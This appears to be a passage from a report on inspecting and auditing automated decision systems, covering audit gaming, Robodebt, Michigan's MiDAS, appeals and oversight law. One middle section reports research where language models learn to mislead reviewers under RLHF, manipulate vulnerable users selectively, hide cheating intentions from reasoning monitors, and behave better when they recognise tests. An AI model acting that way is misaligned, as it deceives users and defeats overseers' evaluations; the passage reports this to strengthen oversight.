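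The improvement depends on how cautious the operator is. An operator that can't see the auditor's selection might get an unlucky one, so the calculation assumes it erases the entire gap instead of half. For the criminal records, this means changing 156 of the 2,778 answers in the pool (5.6%), compared with 39 of 1,389 (2.8%) in an ordinary audit. But an operator willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could change just 78 answers in the pool, again 2.8%, so each canary would be no more likely to catch it than in an ordinary audit. With the questions hidden, this operator still couldn't be sure of passing.

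The pool must also resemble the cases the system handles in practice. Godinot and colleagues call their protocol a proof of concept and point out that an operator can still doctor its answers to the pool as a whole. Letting auditors send their own encrypted questions would remove the need for a shared pool, but running a large model on encrypted data is slow and often requires changes to the model.

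### Changes after the audit

An operator can also pass an audit honestly and then change its model. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume that the auditor can repeat its old questions, so the new model has to give the same answers to those but can answer any others differently. If the operator's models are flexible enough to fit any set of answers, keeping the old answers fixed doesn't restrict how the new model answers other questions. The paper proves that in this case no strategy for choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling.

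To learn how the system works after the audit, an auditor has to return with new questions, preferably on a date the operator can't predict. If audits happen at the same time every year, the operator knows that nobody will be checking between them.

Cryptographic proofs could make a secret change of model detectable. The operator would publish a digest that commits it to one model, and attach a proof to each answer showing that this model produced it. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the model's parameters. If the decisions sent to claimants also carried proofs, it would be possible to detect an operator using one model for auditors and another for the public.

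Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper notes that these proofs generally require the operator's active cooperation and may need a lot of extra computing. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* adds that regulation does not currently support them. A proof also can't establish that the model is fair or that the facts fed into it were true. If a data feed drops a claimant's second child, the supplier can still prove that the correct model processed the incomplete file.

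### Auditors who work for the operator

The discussion so far has assumed that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) considers audits that several organisations, such as hospitals or employers, carry out together. Each organisation may have only a few suitable test cases, and privacy law may stop it from sharing them. The organisations can query the same language model separately and pool only the counts, such as how many cases from each group received a positive decision. Adding up the counts gives the same result that one auditor would get with all the cases.

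However, nobody can check another participant's counts. In one experiment, 20 honest auditors examined a language model that labelled comments as toxic or harmless. The model labelled comments about Muslims toxic more often than comments about Christians, by 22.8 percentage points. When two dishonest auditors joined and reported invented counts, the combined estimate of the gap moved into the range that passed as fair, and a third dishonest auditor pushed it past zero.

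The proposed defence divides the audit into rounds with a fixed number of queries, and gives less weight to auditors whose reports conflict with their own earlier ones. It doesn't compare auditors with each other, because that would be unfair to honest auditors with unusual cases. In tests, the defence never let a moderately or very unfair model pass, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, though it was less reliable for models close to the limit.

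Biswas and colleagues assume that the auditors know each other's identities, that the dishonest ones don't coordinate, and that the operator can't tell the auditors' queries from ordinary ones. In practice, dishonest auditors would have strong reason to coordinate. An auditor who invented similar counts in every round might also look consistent, and then only the limit on queries per round would contain the damage.

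### Training towards approval

Because developers often train language models on people's ratings, a system can learn to mislead reviewers without anyone wanting it to. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, a the share of correct outputs that reviewers approve, and b the share of wrong outputs that they approve. The overall approval rate is

c × a + (1 − c) × b.

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and reviewers approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 65%. If training raises the share of correct outputs to 74%, approval rises to 77%. But approval also rises to 77% if the share of correct outputs stays at 50% and reviewers start approving 64% of the wrong ones. A training process that uses only approvals rewards both changes equally.

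Wen and colleagues showed this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of the models' answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. People approved more of the answers after the models were trained this way, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

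The experiment used small models that are now old, and its reviewers had little time, so the size of the effect may be different today. But the incentive is the same for a better model as long as reviewers mistake some of its wrong answers for right ones. Reviewers who get fifteen minutes for a benefits claim have little more time than Wen's participants had.

Later work found that the effect can be selective. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models could learn to manipulate those users and behave well with the rest. A reviewer who read a small random sample of conversations would see mostly good behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can produce this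 behaviour, but not how common it is.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that one likely cause was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results. The trial was unlikely to expose the fault because it measured users' approval, which the model had learned to win.

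Inspecting a model's reasoning has the same weakness if developers train on what they find. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its intention to do so. When they penalised it for writing down these intentions, it learned to leave them out and, under strong enough pressure, kept cheating. The monitor that read its reasoning then caught less of the cheating. The researchers advised developers against applying such strong pressure to a model's written reasoning.

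An agency can keep some of its inspections reliable by not using their results for training. Suppose the benefits system writes a justification for each refusal, and the supplier retrains it on the refusals that reviewers approve. The agency could have two of its ten reviewers check a random sample of 12,000 claims against the original documents, without reading the justifications, and keep their findings out of the training data. If the other eight reviewers' approval rate rose while the error rate in this sample stayed the same, the system would probably have become more persuasive rather than more accurate. The drawback is that the supplier couldn't use these 12,000 carefully checked decisions to improve the system.

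### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests from its training text, which contains a great deal about how people test AI systems. Artificial tests also tend to have telltale features, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. A score of 0.83 means that, 83% of the time, the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Because the researchers asked directly, the result shows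 that models can tell tests from real use, but not that they do so unprompted or act on it.

Developers also count how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report published with the model, reported this in about 13% of transcripts from its automated behaviour tests. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found no egregious misbehaviour in an early version. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

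These rates are hard to interpret. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate may only mean that the model writes less about its situation. A model may also suspect a test during real use, in which case its suspicion doesn't distinguish tests from real use. And a model that recognises a test may behave no differently because of it.

If a model can recognize tests, its measured rate of misbehavior could be far below its rate in real use. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it treats 13% of tests as tests, testers will measure a rate of 1.74%, close to the true rate. If it treats 95% of them as tests, they will measure 0.1%. More generally, if the model treats a share r of tests and a share s of real situations as tests, the measured rate is (1 − r)/(1 − s) times the rate in real use. Testers can get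 at best a rough idea of r from the published percentages, and they usually can't learn anything about s.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo trained two of OpenAI's models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. However, the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions. As OpenAI and Apollo acknowledge, part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

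Anthropic similarly treated Sonnet 4.5's comments as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic, but still judged the model safer than its predecessors. It also used white-box access to suppress internal representations that seemed connected with recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This is stronger evidence than a count of the model's remarks, though suppressing part of a model's internal state can also disturb other behaviour.

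A model is more likely to treat a test like real work if the test is realistic, just as a good canary looks to an operator like any other query. The easiest way to make a test realistic is to use real cases. The benefits agency could mix last year's claims, with new names and dates, into the daily stream. This would work well for a system that only returns a decision. An AI agent that can send payments is harder to test, because the agency has to give it a substitute for the real payment system, and any difference between the two could reveal the test.

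## Turning what inspectors find into changes in the system

The fault in the benefits agency's handling of second children produces 20 wrong decisions every working day, or about 4,400 a year. Reviewers who read 6% of claims and notice half of the errors in them would correct about 130 of these decisions in a year. If the agency does nothing more, reviewers will correct another 130 the next year, and about 4,300 other families will still lose money each year.

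The agency needs both case correction, which replaces one wrong decision, and system correction, which changes the rule, data or software that keeps producing wrong decisions. Repairing the data feed protects future claimants but does not compensate families the agency has already underpaid, so someone also has to search the records for those families and reopen their claims.

### From a finding to a fix

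A reviewer's discovery has to get through six steps before the agency can be confident that it has fixed the system.

| Step | How it can break | How that shows |
|---|---|---|
| Finding: someone notices a wrong output | Reviewers check the output against the same faulty rule that produced it | Claimants complain about decisions that reviewers approved |
| Record: the reviewer writes down what was wrong | The reviewer corrects the amount but notes no cause | Nobody can count the corrections that involved a missing child |
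| Pattern: someone connects similar findings | Each finding goes to a different office | Staff treat the tenth identical error as a new one |
| Diagnosis: someone works out the cause | The supplier can't or won't explain it | Repairs deal with symptoms, and the error returns |
| Authority: someone changes or stops the system | Those who understand the fault can't stop the system, and those who can have reasons not to | Written warnings pile up while the system keeps running |
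| Verification: someone checks the change | Managers close the matter when the new software arrives | Nobody has tested new decisions for the old error |

If each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time (an invented rate) and the failures are independent, only about 26% of findings (0.8⁶) lead to a verified change.

Verifying a repair can take little work once the agency knows the cause of the fault. Suppose the fault used to affect one in ten claims from families with two children. If it were still there, a random sample of 29 such claims would contain no affected claims less than 5% of the time, so one reviewer could test the repair in about a day. If the agency sampled from all claims, of which the fault affected only one in 225, it would need 673 claims for the same test.

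### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover alleged overpayments of welfare benefits. It began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. Before then, officials investigated about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches between tax records and declared income. The online scheme sent 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to explain the mismatch. These figures come from the 2023 report of a royal commission, a powerful public inquiry. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the report's overview at length.

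By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight. The tax records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. If a recipient did not reply, could not explain the mismatch or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 (an invented rule), the system will calculate an overpayment of A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. It will bill the student A$2,275 plus a 10% penalty, although the student owes nothing.

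Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. By late January 2017, the scheme had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the Australian judge Kyrou (2024). In March 2017, for example, the law professor Terry Carney, then a tribunal member, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt.

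Each ruling applied to one person. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, carried out the tribunal's orders in that person's case and kept averaging other people's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but decisions there, unlike first-tier decisions, usually became public. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against one such appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". When a recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging.

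Some officials may honestly have missed the pattern. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews had never read a key 2017 ruling, and that there were about 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. At that rate, roughly one decision in 200 questioned averaging. Kyrou adds that nobody told the head of the department about the rulings, although the law required the head to take account of them. But the department's lawyers reviewed the rulings, and the recommendation of May 2018 shows that at least one person understood what they meant for the whole scheme.

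An outside inspection made the scheme harder to stop. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised technical problems but reported that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". He was satisfied that its rules reflected the law. The department's staff had contributed a good deal to his report, and ministers then cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful. Checking the system's calculations could not reveal that it should not have been averaging people's income.

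Court cases brought the scheme to an end. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November, as the government prepared to settle a second Federal Court case, it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. This was 32 months after Carney's ruling. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the scheme conducted 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. About four in five reviews therefore came after the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had, in the royal commission's view, become apparent.

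The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The larger figure probably includes the refunds, because an earlier publication, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and that the government had recovered almost A$752 million of that debt.

Carney later pointed out, in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), that the tribunal had dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts. Australia has since replaced the tribunal, and Kyrou writes that the new tribunal's president must by law report systemic problems to ministers and publish decisions that reach significant legal conclusions. He believes these provisions would have led the tribunal to act against averaging by March 2017, though he accepts that a department could still avoid a ruling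 by settling. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, calls the reforms promising but untested against systemic harm, and argues that they do little about its deeper causes.

The government also publishes its progress on each of the commission's recommendations, for example in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). A status list can show that a department has set up a procedure for spotting important rulings, but not whether the procedure works. An auditor could test the procedure by picking several important rulings from the past year and checking whether each reached the head of the department.

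### Michigan's MiDAS

In 2013 Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) for unemployment insurance. The software identified suspected fraud and, in many cases, also decided that the claimant had committed it and set the penalty. Claimants could owe four times the disputed amount on top of repaying it, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds, according to Government Technology.

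MiDAS produced about 53,600 findings of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, when the agency stopped letting the computer decide alone. The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made by itself and found that 93% were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the number of wrong findings as 20,965. The 93% error rate applies only to the computer's own fraud findings, not to everything MiDAS did, and some claimants cleared of fraud may still have received too much money through an honest mistake.

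The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual ones. Staff had plainly let thousands of mistakes through, and the lower reversal rate doesn't prove that they caught half of the computer's mistakes, because these may have been different kinds of cases. Michigan's remedy was to have trained staff make every fraud determination, so the agency needed to check that this worked better than the old mix of staff and software.

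Outsiders also had difficulty diagnosing what went wrong. Officials refused to explain why MiDAS had accused so many innocent people, and would neither confirm nor deny that there had been a problem moving data from a 30-year-old computer. Government Technology had to look for clues in internal records and in the decisions of judges who heard claimants' appeals.

After the automatic decisions stopped in August 2015, earlier ones continued to cause harm. In January 2017, a federal judge approved an agreement that the state would halt collection from people with fraud findings from the period of automatic decisions, unless staff individually reviewed a case and confirmed the finding (Associated Press gave late February as the deadline). The agreement settled a federal lawsuit and made the agency's reforms binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches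 agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). In 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action for damages in the state courts.

The agency finished its review in August 2017 and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). The agency had taken two years to get from stopping the faulty process to reviewing the decisions it had produced.

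### Appeals as inspection by the people affected

An appeal is a case review that the affected person starts. Claimants know things that are not in the file, such as which months they worked, and they have a strong reason to look for mistakes. But they choose which cases to bring, so the results come from an unrepresentative group of decisions.

Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the US federal marketplace for individual health plans, denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024. KFF counted at least 262,982 appeals to the insurers, or about 0.3% of those denials, in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials and reversed the rest.

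Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the results would show only that about 0.1% of the 85 million denials were wrong and about 0.2% were right, leaving the other 99.7% unknown. A company therefore can't infer from the 0.3% appeal rate that patients accept nearly all its denials, nor can a critic infer from the 34% reversal rate that 34% of all denials are wrong.

Suppose that 2% of the denials are wrong, and that 5.3% of wrongly denied patients appeal but only 0.2% of the others do. About 0.3% of all denials would then lead to an appeal, and about a third of those appeals would succeed. The same two figures would result if 34% of denials were wrong and every patient was equally likely to appeal.

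People have many reasons not to appeal. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. Robodebt's letters did not show how the department had calculated a debt. Recipients needed payslips from as long as five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

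Michigan's review gives direct evidence about people who don't appeal. Michigan Public's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reports that the state examined more than 62,000 cases in which claimants had not appealed a fraud penalty, and reversed about 44,000. An official who took these claimants' silence as agreement would have been wrong about most of them. MiDAS was an exceptionally bad system, so its 70% reversal rate can't be used to estimate the error rate among unappealed insurance denials.

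The outcome of an appeal doesn't always show whether the denial was correct either. In an internal appeal the insurer judges its own decision, so it may uphold a mistake. It may also reverse a denial that was correct based on the original file, because the patient has since sent a missing document. When a provider resubmits a denied claim and the insurer pays it, the claim isn't counted as denied, so the figures leave out any error corrected this way. Insurers denied a similar share of claims in 2023 but upheld only 56% of appeals, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*. The increase to 66% could mean that insurers made fewer wrong denials, that patients appealed weaker cases, or that insurers became less willing to admit mistakes.

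The benefits agency could estimate its error rate by having reviewers read a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. A sample of 1,000 would take one reviewer about two months. Appeals are better for discovering what kinds of mistakes the system makes. Carney needed only one recipient's case to identify a fault that affected hundreds of thousands of people, and an estimate of the error rate would not have shown the fault as clearly.

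### Moral crumple zones

When a fault stays in the system, it keeps producing wrong decisions that someone has to answer for, and the reviewer is often the most visible person. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

Chiodo and colleagues apply the idea to the first death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car, in March 2018. Uber was testing the car, and its employee in the driver's seat was supposed to keep her hands and feet near the controls without touching them. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her, partly because its designers had not programmed it to recognise people crossing outside a crosswalk. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before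 the impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. Criminal liability fell on the driver and not on Uber.

The driver was partly to blame. She had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and might have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road. But Uber had designed a job whose long periods of inactivity made inattention likely, and investigators criticised the company's safety culture. Blaming the driver alone gives Uber little reason to change the job or the software.

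Chiodo and colleagues point out that blame is easiest to assign when a person only approves or rejects a finished decision, because the record shows who approved it, but that this arrangement also gives the person the least influence. If the person and the system exchange questions and answers throughout, the record shows more of how the decision was made, but it is harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. For these cases, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British rulings about workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. No one could prove which exposure had caused the disease, so the courts divided liability according to how much exposure each employer was responsible for. At the benefits agency, a similar approach might divide the cost of a wrong refusal between the agency and its supplier, according to how much each contributed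 to the risk.

### Who can stop the system

Someone should be responsible for the system's mistakes, even though it is unfair to blame a reviewer. If the supplier relies on reviewers to catch its mistakes, and the reviewers assume that the supplier has tested the software, each can leave the problem to the other. An agency needs a named person who has to act on findings and has the power to change or stop the system. Chiodo and colleagues cite a list of conditions for effective oversight that includes an adequate understanding of the system and the power to intervene. A benefits reviewer with fifteen minutes for a file neither understands the data feed adequately nor has the power to intervene in it. A senior official in charge of the whole system could meet both conditions.

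The people with this power may not want to use it. Ministers had approved Robodebt as the main part of a budget package that they expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reports that the Michigan agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and that people had linked the growth to MiDAS. An official who has to find replacement money before stopping a system will be tempted to delay by asking for another legal opinion.

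The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that both departments set up ways to bring significant rulings to their senior officials. It also recommended a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. These measures would help find faults and recognise patterns, but the power to audit a system would not by itself allow the body to stop it.

An agency could reduce the temptation to delay by agreeing beforehand when to suspend a rule. For example, it could suspend any rule that a tribunal has rejected five times, unless the official in charge publishes reasons for keeping it. Robodebt would have met that condition long before its 431st rejection. The agency should suspend only the disputed rule. In Robodebt, officials could have stopped averaging incomes and still recovered debts they could prove from payslips. Pausing debt collection does limited harm, because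 the government can usually collect a genuine debt later. Pausing payments is riskier, so a benefits agency should suspend the disputed refusals and keep paying everyone else.

Naming the official in advance also makes it easier to establish afterwards who knew what. Robodebt's averaging ended in November 2019, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) did not begin investigating the people referred to it over the scheme until April 2025. People may leave their jobs in the meantime, so the royal commission wanted the law to make clear that former agency heads can face an inquiry into their conduct.

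## Checking whether an inspection regime works and meets the law

An organisation that relies on human review may have to prove to a court or a regulator that the review is real. What counts as proof depends on the law, and a review can satisfy the law without reducing errors.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

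Just having an employee click on every decision does not stop the decisions from counting as "solely" automated. European regulators wrote in guidelines that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", a passage the Dutch data protection authority quotes in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The court also treated Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles for drivers as automated decisions.

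SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Article 22 of the GDPR may therefore apply to a company that supplies scores, even if its customer issues the final decision.

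The penalties can be large. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings with no human intervention, according to CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French regulator, had received the original complaint, which dates from 2020 and involved more than 170 drivers. Uber is appealing, and says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation, according to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026).

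If a bank refuses 99% of the people with low scores, its staff may be copying the score, or they may be reading every application and finding that the score is nearly always right. The rate of agreement is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding out what the staff would have decided if the score had been different.

### The British test

Since 5 February 2026, the UK's version of Article 22 has allowed most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. Previously it banned them with narrow exceptions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records an agency might use to decide disability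 claims.

A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that the person involved must be able to influence the decision before it is applied, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the scoring model doesn't count, because the designers finished their work long before anyone submitted an application.

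A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO examined how over 30 employers used automated recruitment tools. Most of the employers believed that their managers made the decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review them all. The manager reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although the same manager makes a real decision about the green candidates.

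The test therefore applies to each person, not to the process as a whole. Even if the benefits agency's ten reviewers work perfectly, only 60,000 of the one million claimants have had a human decision. The agency may learn a great deal about the other 940,000 decisions by reviewing a sample, but those decisions were still made without human involvement.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the law tightened. Its report of 14 September 2026 concludes that the "mere presence" of a person in the loop is not enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output, according to Crick's summary in *Human rights in the loop* (2026). Crick, a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view. The committee also wants a single regulator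 with power to punish wrongdoing, and wants people to be told when AI may significantly affect them, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The government missed its deadline to respond and has made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### The EU's AI Act

The GDPR mostly concerns the organisation that makes a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build high-risk systems, including many used to decide benefits, credit and employment. These companies must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the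 system. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The EU has postponed all of these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as benefits and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A supplier could provide a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and its customers' reviewers could still miss nine errors out of ten. The Act excludes simple software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a system like Robodebt, which averaged incomes by a fixed formula. In Europe, the GDPR would still apply to such a system.

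### California's rule on corroboration

US lawmakers have described the human's job in many ways. SSRC's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* found bills that require "oversight", "meaningful review", "affirmative review" or "intervention", and others that make a human the "final" decision-maker. California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, is more specific. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a word the law doesn't define, a person must corroborate the output. An employer that can't corroborate the output may not use it.

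The corroboration requirement is weak because a reviewer can meet it with the same data the system used. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer may use other evidence, such as witness interviews or personnel files, or "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system). If a warehouse worker's faulty scanner records two hours of idleness and the system recommends dismissal, the reviewer can corroborate the recommendation by finding those two hours in the scanner's log. A California Legislature analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", which would have given the reviewer a reason to ask the worker what happened.

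Once someone has shown that an employer used such a system to discipline a worker, the law requires the employer to prove that it either did not rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. This helps workers, who are poorly placed to prove a violation themselves, as the patients who sued Cigna discovered. But workers can't sue under the law (SmarterArticles, 2026, *No Robo Bosses Act*), so they depend on the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to enforce it.

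The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper investigation takes an hour and costs $50, an employer that considers only this penalty saves money by skipping investigations unless the state penalises more than one violation in ten. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees in cases that the state brings, which makes skipping investigations less attractive.

### Local Law 144 and the limits of impact ratios

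New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year, publish a summary of each audit, and notify candidates about the tool. It doesn't require anyone to review individual decisions.

The main statistic is the impact ratio. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often.

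| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 80 | 20% | 0.67 |

Auditors make the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, but may then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

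For tools that produce a score, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 35 of them are men, then 17.5% of men and 2.5% of women get an interview. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.14, but the published audit doesn't include any figure that would show this.

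Under the city's rules, human involvement can also exempt a tool from the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that describes the score as one consideration among several can therefore decide that it needs no audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing report. The employer may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. The published ratios are also a poor sample, because an employer with an embarrassing result has a strong reason to decide that its tool isn't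 covered.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Candidates seldom know that a tool rejected them, so the lack of complaints was not good evidence of compliance. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors called the city's helpline about automated hiring tools, staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

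### Green's case against relying on reviewers

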